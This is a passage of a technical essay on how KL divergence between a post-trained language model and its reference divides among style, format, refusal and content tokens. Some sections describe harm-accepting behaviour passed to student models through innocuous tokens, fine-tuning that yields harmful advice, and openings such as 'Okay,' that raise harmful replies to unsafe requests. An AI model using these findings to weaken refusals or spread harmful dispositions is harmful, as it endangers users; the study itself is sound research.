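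| Model | Base, simple template | Base, three plain examples | Base, URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | – | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The three plain examples did little for Llama-2-7B, while URIAL closed most of the gap and put the other two base models ahead of their post-trained versions. URIAL also adds instructions, so the improvement over plain examples isn't due to style alone. Still, this is good evidence that the base models could already produce most of what the judges rewarded. It is much weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning, because clarity and engagement are partly matters of form, and a judge may also mark a well-organised answer up for helpfulness. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, before long stages of RLVR became common. (RLVR also shifts few positions,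 but those can matter a great deal to the result.)

### KL by role

Yang and colleagues measured KL while training a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to match one with 8 billion. Their KL compares a student with its teacher, whereas post-training KL compares a model with its earlier self, but both can be broken down by token in the same way. They used simple rules to sort tokens into four roles: the final answer line, numeric values, arithmetic and other text.

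In the student's responses to 100 chart questions before this training, the answer line made up 6% of the tokens and 14% of the KL, or 2.3 times the average KL per token. The responses averaged about 116 tokens and 55 nats, so the answer line accounted for roughly 7.6 nats over about seven tokens.

The student quickly learned to write the answer line. During training on charts, the line's concentration averaged 1.3 over the first ten steps, 0.42 over the next ten and 0.27 at the end. The average KL per token fell from 0.41 to 0.15 nats over the same period. Multiplying the concentration by this average gives the KL per answer-line token, which fell about thirteenfold, from about 0.53 to 0.04 nats, while the average for all tokens fell less than threefold. The KL on numeric values stayed at 0.29 to 0.43 times the average throughout, so it fell at roughly the same rate as the KL on other tokens.

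On geometry problems instead of charts, the same two models gave different results, and the answer line started at only 0.45. Concentrations measured on one task therefore shouldn't be used to interpret a KL from another. Yang and colleagues also warn that low KL on a token means only that the models agree, possibly on a wrong number.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between style and content. The teacher and student share the same weights, but the teacher's prompt contains a maths problem and its worked solution, while the student's contains only the problem. The KL therefore comes from the difference between their prompts. With Qwen3-8B and thinking mode off for both, the average KL was 0.56 nats on style tokens, 0.05 on maths tokens and 0.11 on the rest. Across three model sizes and four combinations of thinking modes, style tokens had 5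 to 13 times as much KL as maths tokens.

These averages come from only ten problems, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many tokens were in each group, so each group's share of the total KL is unknown. Suppose 30% of the tokens were mathematical. In the Qwen3-8B example, style tokens would then account for 24% of the KL if they made up 5% of all tokens, and 62% if they made up 20%. The values also can't be summed into a sequence-level KL, because Zhao and colleagues computed KL(teacher‖student) on text the student wrote.

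The word list used to identify style tokens is broad. Along with "okay" and "basically", it includes "wait", "but", "check", "therefore", "alternatively" and "approach". In a reasoning trace, "wait" may be a verbal habit, or it may mark the point where the model detects a mistake and starts again. A teacher that has seen the solution would be expected to give "but" a higher probability right after a wrong step. Some of the KL on style tokens could therefore come from the teacher's access to the solution.

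One training result suggests that much of this KL was of little use. Zhao and colleagues capped how much any single vocabulary entry could add to the KL at a position, which reduces the weight of the largest differences. With the cap, Qwen3-1.7B trained more stably and avoided a collapse in accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems. But the cap applies to every kind of token, so this doesn't show that style tokens were the problem. A more direct test would compare leaving out the KL on style tokens with leaving it out on an equal number of other tokens. One can also avoid word lists, for example by training only an output layer to absorb the style.

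### Letting the KL choose the tokens

Instead of fixing the roles in advance, one can start from the positions with the highest KL and see what they have in common. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* did this with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a preview. One version answered prompts from real chatbot conversations, and each position received a score:

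$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{H_1+H_2}$$

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. At each high-scoring position, both models wrote 20 short continuations, and another language model described how the two sets differed.

The differences were mostly in LaTeX and Markdown use, with minor variations in wording. For instance, in a reply offering several anniversary messages, the preview introduced the next group with a Markdown heading in all 20 continuations, while the stable version used bold text in all 20. The paper suggests that token-level methods may be inherently poor at finding more abstract differences.

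That may be true, but the score also favours formatting. Suppose one model uses double dollar signs 99.9% of the time at some position and the other does so 1% of the time. The KL is 4.6 nats and the two entropies add up to only 0.064, so the score is 72. At another position, one model chooses evenly among 50 words and the other always uses the same one. The KL there is 3.9 nats, but the entropies also add up to 3.9, so the score is 1. Dividing by entropy gives high scores to positions where both models have low entropy but disagree, which is where one would expect fixed formatting conventions. The mode collapse described in the previous section would score low. Since the paper doesn't add up the KL by role, its result shows that the two versions have different formatting habits, but not that formatting makes up most of the KL between them. Ranking positions by KL alone would be a better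 way to find out.

The same paper also compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, using methods other than KL. The results show how a rare change can matter more than a common one. Average response length fell from 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning. Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice appeared in responses to only 3.4% of the test prompts, and the judge attributed it to the fine-tuned model every time.

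No one has published the KL by role for this pair, but a rough calculation shows how averaging can make a large but rare change look small. If stopping early adds 5 nats of KL to every response, and harmful advice adds 20 nats to the 3.4% of responses where it occurs, the harmful advice averages 0.68 nats per response, or 12% of the two combined. Someone who looked only at the largest role would conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model to be brief. It helps to calculate the shares separately for different kinds of prompt and to read the individual responses with the highest total KL.

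### When a style word is a decision

Refusals are the clearest case in which words that look like style can change the substance of a response. Lin and colleagues discuss "sorry" and "cannot" alongside polite openings, but whether a reply to a dangerous request begins with "Sorry" or "Sure" usually determines whether the user gets help. Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that safety alignment can depend heavily on the first few output tokens. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) mentions this result as background to its own experiments.

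If the reference refuses a request 5% of the time, the trained model always refuses it, and every refusal starts with "Sorry", then the first token has a KL of 3.0 nats and the rest of the refusal may add almost nothing. An analysis that labels "Sorry" as a persona marker would attribute the whole change to manner. Refusal phrases therefore need a separate role, and the label should depend on what follows, because "Sorry" can also begin a helpful reply, such as "Sorry to hear that, here is how to fix it".

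Tang and Yen show that less conspicuous words can also carry a difference in behaviour. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. They then had both versions answer ordinary science and knowledge questions, and trained smaller models on each version's correct answers. The smaller models' choices shifted towards those of their teachers. In test scenarios where an operational goal conflicted with human safety, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, and 31.0% after training on the other teacher's.

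To find out which tokens were responsible, Tang and Yen marked a token as a "divergence token" when the teacher that wrote the answer ranked it first and the other teacher ranked a different token first. These made up about 2% of positions. The most common ones were mostly function words, punctuation and formatting symbols, and none of the forty most common for either teacher was related to harm or safety. Like Lin and colleagues, Tang and Yen compare rankings and don't measure KL. They also compare two trained models with each other, not with a reference.

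The distribution over word classes differed between the two teachers.

| Teacher | Symbols | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding, share of divergence tokens | 24% | 50% | 26% |
| Harm-avoiding, rate relative to average | 0.56 | 2.26 | 0.74 |
| Harm-accepting, share of divergence tokens | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| Harm-accepting, rate relative to average | 0.47 | 1.26 | 1.49 |

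The relative rates are like KL concentration, but measure disagreements instead of nats. Function words such as "the" and "is" dominate only for the harm-avoiding teacher, while content words lead for the other teacher. The content words, which included "spread" and "highlights", weren't obviously about safety either.

Whether a word was a divergence token also varied from one use to another. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its uses by the harm-accepting teacher and in none of its uses by the harm-avoiding one. "The" was a divergence token 454 times in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but in only 0.4% of its uses. So roles have to be assigned to each occurrence of a word in context, which a word list can't do.

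Tang and Yen then repeated the training of the smaller student models while ignoring the divergence tokens. For Granite-4.1-8B, the gap in harm avoidance between the two students fell to 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26.1 when they ignored the same number of random tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to 19.6 points, compared with 27.1. Accuracy on held-out questions hardly changed. About 2% of the tokens therefore accounted for a disproportionate share of the difference in behaviour, though a substantial gap remained in both models.

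The experiment shows that words like "how" in a physics answer contain information about the model that wrote them, and that another model can pick up the associated tendency by training on them. The word itself isn't a decision about harm, and replacing it with a synonym would probably make no difference to a reader. Finding that most of the KL falls on function words and discourse markers therefore tells us where the two models' predictions differ, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the trained model behaves elsewhere.

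### Style that was already in the reference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that the style of AI assistants doesn't come from alignment training, because base models and their instruction-tuned versions show no statistically significant difference in how far they depart from human writing. If this were right, a large KL on style tokens would be puzzling.

Mahapatra used text-matching rules to count 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". Each model wrote 1,000 responses to 15 essay prompts, and Mahapatra divided the frequency of each feature by its frequency in a large collection of human text. The comparison covers 13 models. The abstract gives 17, possibly because it also counts four small models Mahapatra trained for a separate experiment. Only four pairs consist of a base model and a tuned one, and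 the table gives their average ratios to human text.

| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

In three of the four pairs, the tuned model was much further from human text than the base model. The *p*-values are high because the ratios vary enormously between features and there are only 24 features. The test is too weak to show that the two kinds of model are equally far from human writing, and the averages suggest that they aren't. The Mistral pair also isn't a clean comparison, because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2.

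The largest ratio depends almost entirely on the choice of human text. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as its baseline, and headings alone account for more than four fifths of the model's average ratio of 104.6. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with Dolma, where headings were extremely rare, and most of the other models with the Pile, where they were about 800 times more common. Measured against the Pile, the same OLMo responses would have a ratio of about 2.6 for headings. Neither the 1,194% increase nor the *p*-value is therefore good evidence of whether tuning transformed the style.

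Mahapatra's results do support the more modest claim that base models already overuse some of these features when asked for an essay. The base Llama 3.1 8B wrote "delve into" about 178 times as often as the phrase appeared in the human text. Mahapatra attributes this partly to the prompts, which all called for formal exposition, while the human text came from many kinds of document. That mismatch doesn't affect KL from a reference, because both models receive the same prompt. A phrase adds nothing to the KL if the reference would have used it just as often, however artificial it sounds.

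Two models can also be equally far from human writing on average and still have a large KL between them, if one overuses headings and the other overuses "in conclusion". To find out whether a mannerism contributes to the KL, one can count how often it appears in the reference model's responses to the same prompts, then check the KL on its tokens in the trained model's responses.

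## Separating form from content and measuring what remains

The KL on headings and greetings shows where two models' predictions differ, but not how much KL would remain if the reference had used the same headings and greetings, because changing the layout can also change the answer. Three methods give a closer estimate of that remainder: splitting the KL by what each response says, measuring it again after giving the reference the trained model's style, and comparing the KL on passages with similar form but different content.

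### Splitting the KL by answer

Let *c* be the content of a response, for example its final answer to a maths problem. The chain rule used earlier to group responses by meaning gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c)\,\|\,q(c)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid c)\,\|\,q(y\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The total is the KL between the two models' answers plus the expected KL of the wording given the answer.

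Suppose training raises the share of responses in Markdown from 10% to 99% and accuracy from 50% to 80%, and that format and accuracy are independent in both models. If nothing else about the responses changes, the format contributes

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10}+0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90}=2.22\text{ nats}$$

and the content contributes

$$0.80\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.50}+0.20\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.50}=0.19\text{ nats}$$

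Content is therefore about 8% of the total.

Format and accuracy are often related, though. A model that sets out its working in a list may make fewer mistakes. Suppose the reference was right 80% of the time when it used Markdown and 46.7% of the time in plain text, so its overall accuracy was still 50%. Training then changes only how often the model uses Markdown. Accuracy rises to about 80% as before, but the reference would have done just as well if it had used Markdown as often as the trained model.

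The chain rule can split the KL divergence in either order, and here the order changes how much we attribute to content. We attribute 0.19 nats to content if we split off the answer first, but none if we split off the format first, because the two models are equally accurate within each format.

Splitting off the answer first doesn't always attribute more of the divergence to content. Suppose instead that the reference was right 30% of the time in Markdown and 52.2% in plain text, and that the trained model is right 50% of the time in both. Overall accuracy stays at 50%, so splitting off the answer first attributes nothing to content. Splitting off the format first attributes 0.09 nats to it, because the trained model is more accurate than the reference when answering in Markdown.

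| What training changed | Total KL | Content, if split off first | Content, if format goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and accuracy, independently | 2.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Only the rate of Markdown | 2.22 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Rate of Markdown, and accuracy in Markdown | 2.31 | 0 | 0.09 |

Both orders are valid, and the choice depends on the question. Splitting off the answer first shows whether users get more right answers, and starting with the format is better for finding out if training taught the model anything beyond it. It's better to report both results than their average, which is 0.09 nats in the middle row and isn't useful for either purpose.

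### Splitting by correctness

When a program can check the answers, the simplest content variable is whether the response is right. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this split to design a new training penalty. Let *a* be a model's probability of answering correctly, and let the superscripts + and − mark its distributions over correct and incorrect responses. Then

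$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}_b(a_p\,\|\,a_q)+a_p\,\mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,q^+)+(1-a_p)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^-\,\|\,q^-)$$

Here KL_b is the KL between two right-or-wrong distributions. This is the same chain rule with two groups. The paper states it for KL(reference‖trained), so the weights come from the reference's accuracy instead of the trained model's.

In the independent Markdown example, the change in accuracy contributes 0.19 nats, changes among correct responses contribute 1.78, and changes among incorrect responses contribute 0.44. Computing the KL divergence in the paper's direction instead gives 0.22, 1.91 and 1.91, so the share due to the change in accuracy falls from 8% of the total to less than 6%.

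This split separates correctness from everything else, which isn't quite the same as separating content from form. If a model learns a new method of proof, the resulting KL counts toward the part for correct responses, as does the KL from any new headings. If it swaps one wrong answer for another, the KL counts toward the part for incorrect responses, even though the content has changed.

The accuracy part is still a useful benchmark, because a right-or-wrong reward depends only on accuracy. As noted earlier, the ideal result under such a reward and a KL penalty keeps the reference's proportions among correct responses. The paper proves that it also keeps them among incorrect responses, and that this holds for a penalty in either direction. All of the KL at that ideal result comes from the change in accuracy, and KL(trained‖reference) can't exceed −ln *a_q*, or 0.69 nats for a reference that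 is right half the time. If a trained model has a KL of 40 nats on such a prompt, the reward alone accounts for less than 2% of it. The rest may come from style, mode collapse, longer working or a different method.

The calculation has to be done prompt by prompt, because pooling can hide that training concentrated its effect on the harder prompts. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 80% on half the prompts and stays at 80% on the other half. Pooled accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, which gives 0.19 nats, but the average over prompts is 0.42 nats.

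The KL among correct responses should not be dismissed as harmless rewording. The same paper trained Qwen3 models on maths and then on general chat, with a penalty (CoKL) that applied only to changes among correct maths responses. On its scale, 100 meant a model kept all the maths ability it had before chat training, and 0 meant it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty. Qwen3-1.7B scored 75.1 with CoKL and 72.9 with a penalty on the full KL(reference‖trained). Adding a term that raised accuracy whenever it fell below the reference's made little difference, with a score of 75.8 for this model and slightly lower scores for the other two sizes.

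The paper interprets this as evidence that forgetting comes more from drift among correct responses than from a uniform loss of accuracy. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. The differences are small, and in practice CoKL also pushes accuracy up, because when none of the current model's samples for a prompt is correct, the penalty raises the probability of the reference's correct responses.

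### Splitting the vocabulary

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, make a similar split at each token. They put connectives such as "wait" and "therefore" into a "scaffold" set, together with formatting tokens, and treat the rest of the vocabulary as content. If the trained model gives the scaffold set a total probability of *s* and the reference gives it *t*, then

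$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}_b(s\,\|\,t)+s\,\mathrm{KL}(p^S\,\|\,q^S)+(1-s)\,\mathrm{KL}(p^C\,\|\,q^C)$$

The KL at each position can be split into three parts, which measure the choice between scaffold and content, the choice of scaffold token, and the choice of content token. This split needs only the two next-token distributions and a word list. Labelling tokens by role, in contrast, assigns all the KL at a position to the token the trained model happened to write.

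Suppose the reference model gives "Wait" and "So" 5% probability each, and "12" and "7" 45% each. The trained model gives "Wait" 50%, "So" 10%, "12" 36% and "7" 4%. The KL is 1.04 nats, of which 0.75 comes from writing a connective more often, 0.15 from preferring "Wait" to "So", and 0.15 from preferring "12" to "7".

The odds of "12" over "7" have gone from even to nine to one. On its own, this shift would be 0.37 nats of KL, but it adds only 40% of that here because the trained model writes a connective the other 60% of the time. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that a KL penalty therefore restrains content less as a model puts more probability on connectives. The effect may be smaller over a whole response than at one position, because the model has to write a number eventually, and if it still prefers "12" at that point, the shift adds to the KL there.

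The weak point is the word list, which in its standard version has 71 connectives plus formatting strings, punctuation and white space. It leaves out mathematical operators because they are part of the calculation, but it includes "yes" and "no", so the answer to a yes-or-no question would count as form. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend leaving such words off the list when measuring the variety of answers, and the same precaution makes sense for KL.

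Ordinary connectives carry content too. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the choice of connective gives 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it. That is more than the 0.69 nats needed to settle a choice between two equally likely tokens. Choosing "but" instead of "so" partly determines what comes next, yet the split counts that choice as scaffold. In effect, the split separates out form first at every token.

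Papamichalis and Ruane report shares of entropy, not of KL. On the same set of worked solutions, content made up 73.5% of the entropy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 67.2% for its maths-trained version, and 59.7% for the version that had learned from R1. In two reinforcement-learning runs on the maths model, entropy fell by an average of 0.13 nats, and about 90% of the fall was in content. This is some evidence that such training changes more than the connectives, but the drop is small. A share of lost entropy can also be very different from a share of KL, as the earlier three-option example showed.

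### Giving the reference the style

Splitting off the format first means considering how the reference would behave if it already used the format. A more direct approach is to instruct the reference to use the format and measure the KL again. In the example where training changed only the rate of Markdown, an instruction that made the reference use Markdown 95% of the time, and changed nothing else, would cut the KL from 2.22 nats to 0.02.

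The easiest way to make the reference model imitate the trained model is to prompt it with a few styled examples. Training a small part of the reference, such as its output layer, is a stronger method. At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the output layer, a single matrix, converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only this matrix in the base Llama-2 model, to minimise the KL divergence of Llama-2-chat's next-token distributions from those of the adjusted model.

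They reasoned that changing the output layer can affect how the model picks its words but can't improve how it relates one part of the text to another, so they called whatever the layer could learn "superficial knowledge". The training questions came from GSM8K (arithmetic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and ToxiGen and AdvBench (toxic and harmful responses). The tests used other questions from the same four datasets.

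The table gives scores in per cent for the base model, the base model with the new output layer, and the post-trained model. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both true and informative.

| Model | GSM8K | Share of gain | TruthfulQA | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 → 14.0 → 23.0 | 53% | 34 → 66 → 68 | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 → 22.6 → 32.4 | 62% | 23 → 55 → 71 | 67% |
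| Mistral-7B | 22.4 → 27.7 → 44.0 | 25% | 33 → 64 → 75 | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8 → 67.0 → 72.3 | 38% | 40 → 65 → 74 | 74% |

For the two Llama models combined, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. It recovered a much smaller share of the GSM8K gain for Mistral and Qwen. On AdvBench, the base Llama models gave responses with the worst possible harm rating 66% and 80% of the time, but never did with the new layer.

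These percentages are shares of benchmark gains, so they can't be used as shares of KL. Chen and colleagues also plotted the KL at each token position, averaged over 100 test questions. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer brought the KL there close to zero. Later in the response, the layer reduced the KL, but it stayed clearly above zero.

Whether the layer removed most of the KL depends on the length of the responses. Suppose the first ten tokens had 3 nats each and the next 290 had 0.2 each. The opening would hold 30 nats and the rest 58, so removing all of the KL from the opening would leave about two thirds of the total. A repeat of the experiment should add up the KL over whole responses before and after fitting the layer. If the fit reaches its optimum, the drop in KL on the fitting text equals the KL of the restyled reference from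 the original one, as in the power fit, because the token scores are linear in the layer's weights.

### Is it style?

The bigger question is whether the things an output layer can learn are the same as style. There are several reasons to doubt it.

The layer can learn sharpening, because multiplying the whole matrix by α multiplies every token's score by α, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/α. Some of the KL that the layer removes could therefore be token-level sharpening, so it makes sense to fit a sharpened reference first and then measure how much more KL the layer removes.

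The layer, which has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, can also do a lot with what the hidden state already contains. If the hidden state encodes that a request is dangerous, the layer can learn to turn that into "I cannot", and the AdvBench results suggest that it did. This is a small change to the network, but it affects more than wording, because the user gets a refusal instead of help. Chen and colleagues can still reasonably call it superficial in their sense, since the base model must already have represented the difference between the requests.

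Their arithmetic examples are mixed in the same way. One question asks for the total cost of three dozen doughnuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, given each price per dozen. The base model simply added the three prices. With the new layer, it multiplied each price by the number of dozens, as the chat model did, but added the results incorrectly, getting $894 instead of $694. Multiplying by the quantities is surely part of a solution's content. In another example, about a runner who does three sprints three times a week, the explanation with the new layer was neat but still left out one of the threes.

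However, some of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning to stop after the answer rather than from better arithmetic. The scoring took the last number in the response as the answer. In the sprint example, the base model followed its solution with hints, the last of which said there were 3 sprints per week. Its answer was wrong anyway, but a correct answer followed by the same hints would also have been marked wrong.

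The best evidence that the layer learned something like style comes from moving it between models. Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and its chat version to train a version of the layer that received only the base model's highest token scores instead of its hidden state, then attached it to Llama-2-13B. The 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, a larger gain than the same layer gave the 7B model (from 3.7% to 11.1%). The layer couldn't have contained the 13B model's extra arithmetic ability, so it probably helped that model use ability it already had.

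The KL that remains after fitting the layer isn't a clean measure of content either, because the layer may also fail to learn some aspects of form. Closing with a summary of the user's first point is a matter of form, for example, but the model has to retrieve that point, which may not be readily available in the base model's hidden state.

The choice of method also changes the result a great deal. In the same experiments, the URIAL prompt recovered 6% of the GSM8K gain for Llama-2-7B and 43% for the 13B model, while the output layer recovered 53% and 62%. If "form" means whatever one can give the reference model without retraining the whole network, its share depends on how strong a method one uses.

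A cleaner test would train the layer on the reference's own answers, rewritten in the assistant's style with the facts, method and mistakes unchanged. The training data would then contain no better answers than the reference's own. If the layer still removed most of the KL on new questions, style would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Comparing KL on factual claims

One can try to hold form roughly constant, instead of subtracting it, by comparing the KL on two sets of passages that look alike but that training should have affected differently.

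*Features as Rewards* did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT, which it trained by reinforcement learning to make fewer false claims. The reference was the instruction-tuned model before this training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, identified the factual claims in long answers and marked each as supported or unsupported. Both kinds of claim contain similar material, such as names, dates and citations, so a new greeting or heading style should have little effect on the comparison.

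| Text written by | Direction | KL per token, supported | KL per token, not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | KL(reference‖trained) | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | KL(trained‖reference) | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The KL was 31% higher on unsupported claims in the reference's text and 24% higher in the trained model's text. The paper's main text gives the difference as 10–20%, which doesn't match these averages. The rows differ in both direction and text, so the values should be compared within each row. The standard deviations across responses ranged from 0.007 to 0.012, two to three times the gap, so the average difference is a poor guide to any single response.

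Other checks suggest that the general form of the answers changed little. The trained model made about as many claims per response as the reference (63.4 versus 63.6), and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. It also made about 10% fewer false claims without help from the paper's error-detection system. These results fit the paper's view that training mainly changed what the model outputs when it is likely to be wrong.

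"Mainly" could mislead, though, because about a quarter of the trained model's claims were unsupported. If supported and unsupported claims are about equally long, the unsupported ones account for only about 29% of the KL on claims. The paper doesn't give the KL on the text between claims, so their share of the KL over the whole response is unknown.

The gap also has a simpler possible explanation. A model tends to be less certain when it is making something up, so its next-token distribution is more spread out. Almost any change to the weights could move such a distribution further than one that puts 99% of the probability on a single token. The gap might therefore appear after training that had nothing to do with factual accuracy.

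Two controls would help settle this. The first is to compare supported and unsupported tokens where the reference had about the same entropy. The second is to repeat the measurement on the same claims with a model that had unrelated training, or with a copy of the reference whose weights have been rounded. If the rounded copy also showed 25% to 30% more KL on unsupported claims, the gap would not be evidence that training had targeted them.

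## Swapping tokens to see which differences matter

The KL on a token measures how much training changed the choice of that token, but not how much the choice affects the answer. To measure that effect, researchers let one model write a response, replace some of its tokens with the other model's choices, and check whether accuracy changes.

### Style words that change the answer

Role labels can mislead because every token becomes part of the text the model continues from. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* provides the most extreme case. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the MATH-500 problems when it chose its own opening. Forcing its responses to start with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised this to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with RLVR. RLVR raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%, which adds 0.68 nats of KL if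 we count only whether a response starts that way. Sorting tokens by role would probably put those 0.68 nats under persona markers, although the opening was enough to bring the base model up to the trained model's accuracy.

The effect depends on where the word is inserted. Accuracy was 38% without "Okay". It rose to 69–71% when "Okay" was inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, but fell to 23–30% when it was inserted at the start of a later one. Punctuation also matters. On unsafe requests, responses were harmful 0.2% of the time after the opening with the blank line, and 42.4% of the time after "Okay" followed by a comma, with no blank line before it.

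The word's meaning seems to matter very little. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of training data and retrained the model. When forced to open with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The word works because of what followed it in training, so a label based on its meaning wouldn't capture the effect. The effect varies by model, and the same search found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

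### How a swap works

1. Give both models the same prompt and the same text so far, and compute both next-token distributions.
2. Apply a rule for whether the models differ enough to swap, such as a JS divergence above a threshold or a different top-ranked token.
3. If they do, take the next token from the other model. If not, take it from the model that is writing the response.
4. Add the token to the shared text, and repeat until the response ends.
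5. Grade many of these hybrid responses, and compare their accuracy with that of each model on its own.

A forward swap puts the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses to test whether those tokens are enough to produce the improvement. A reverse swap puts the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses to test whether the improvement depends on the tokens they replace.

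A forward swap is bound to recover some of the improvement. If the rule swaps at every difference, however small, the hybrid simply is the trained model. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* makes this precise for a rule that swaps wherever the token-level KL exceeds a threshold ε:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{hybrid}\,\|\,\text{trained})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ \text{unswapped}}\mathrm{KL}_t(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{trained})\Big]\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

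Here *N*₀ is the number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 950 unswapped tokens, the limit is 28.5 nats. The true value is usually far lower, because the two models agree almost exactly at most of those positions. The informative result of a forward swap is therefore how few tokens need swapping.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) generated text using the base model's most probable token at each position, but replaced it whenever the RL-trained model's most probable token was different. This produced the same text as always taking the RL-trained model's most probable token, so the accuracy had to match exactly. Only 1% to 4% of tokens needed replacing. When the researchers instead inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, accuracy was no better than the base model's alone.

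### Where RLVR changes the next-token distribution

The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* bases its token swaps on a comparison of Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it on AIME 2024. SimpleRL used GRPO with fairly tight limits on each update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further. In the trained models' responses, JS divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

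These percentages come from truncated distributions, which keep only the most probable tokens that together reach 70%. This matches how the team sampled, but it hides some sharpening. If the base model gives a token 75% and the trained model gives it 99.9%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, and the JS divergence is zero. The full KL is 0.28 nats, so a hundred such positions would add 28 nats. The team also found sparse changes when they used the full distributions.

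Where JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 30% of the time, it was also the base model's top token. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's. These rare changes may matter disproportionately, since DAPO made more of them and also improved accuracy much more.

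SFT changed the same base model more broadly than reinforcement learning did, with high divergence at more positions. Divergence was higher near the start of the response but stayed elevated throughout. SFT also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three. With the same amount of data and number of steps, the relative change in the weights was 2.4 times as large after SFT as after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-32B, and nearly seven times as large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

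Some of this probably comes from the training data rather than the training method. The SFT model learned from 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has its own writing style, while DAPO trained on the model's own attempts. Learning to imitate another model's prose would probably shift many positions under any method. Running SFT on correct responses sampled from the base model would be a fairer comparison.

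### Swaps in both directions

The swaps used JS thresholds between 0.03 and 0.1 and a limit of 8,000 tokens per response. The table gives the number of swaps needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy, excluding those where both models drew the same token.

| Test and trained model | Direction | Share of tokens changed | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
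| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 6.47% | 230 | 5% | over 33% |
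| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, changing 38 tokens in a response of roughly 1,000 was enough to reproduce all of SimpleRL's improvement. Accuracy rose steadily as the team allowed more swaps per response, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single token. On AIME 2025, the forward swap scored about one point higher than SimpleRL, but the difference is probably noise because the test has only 30 problems.

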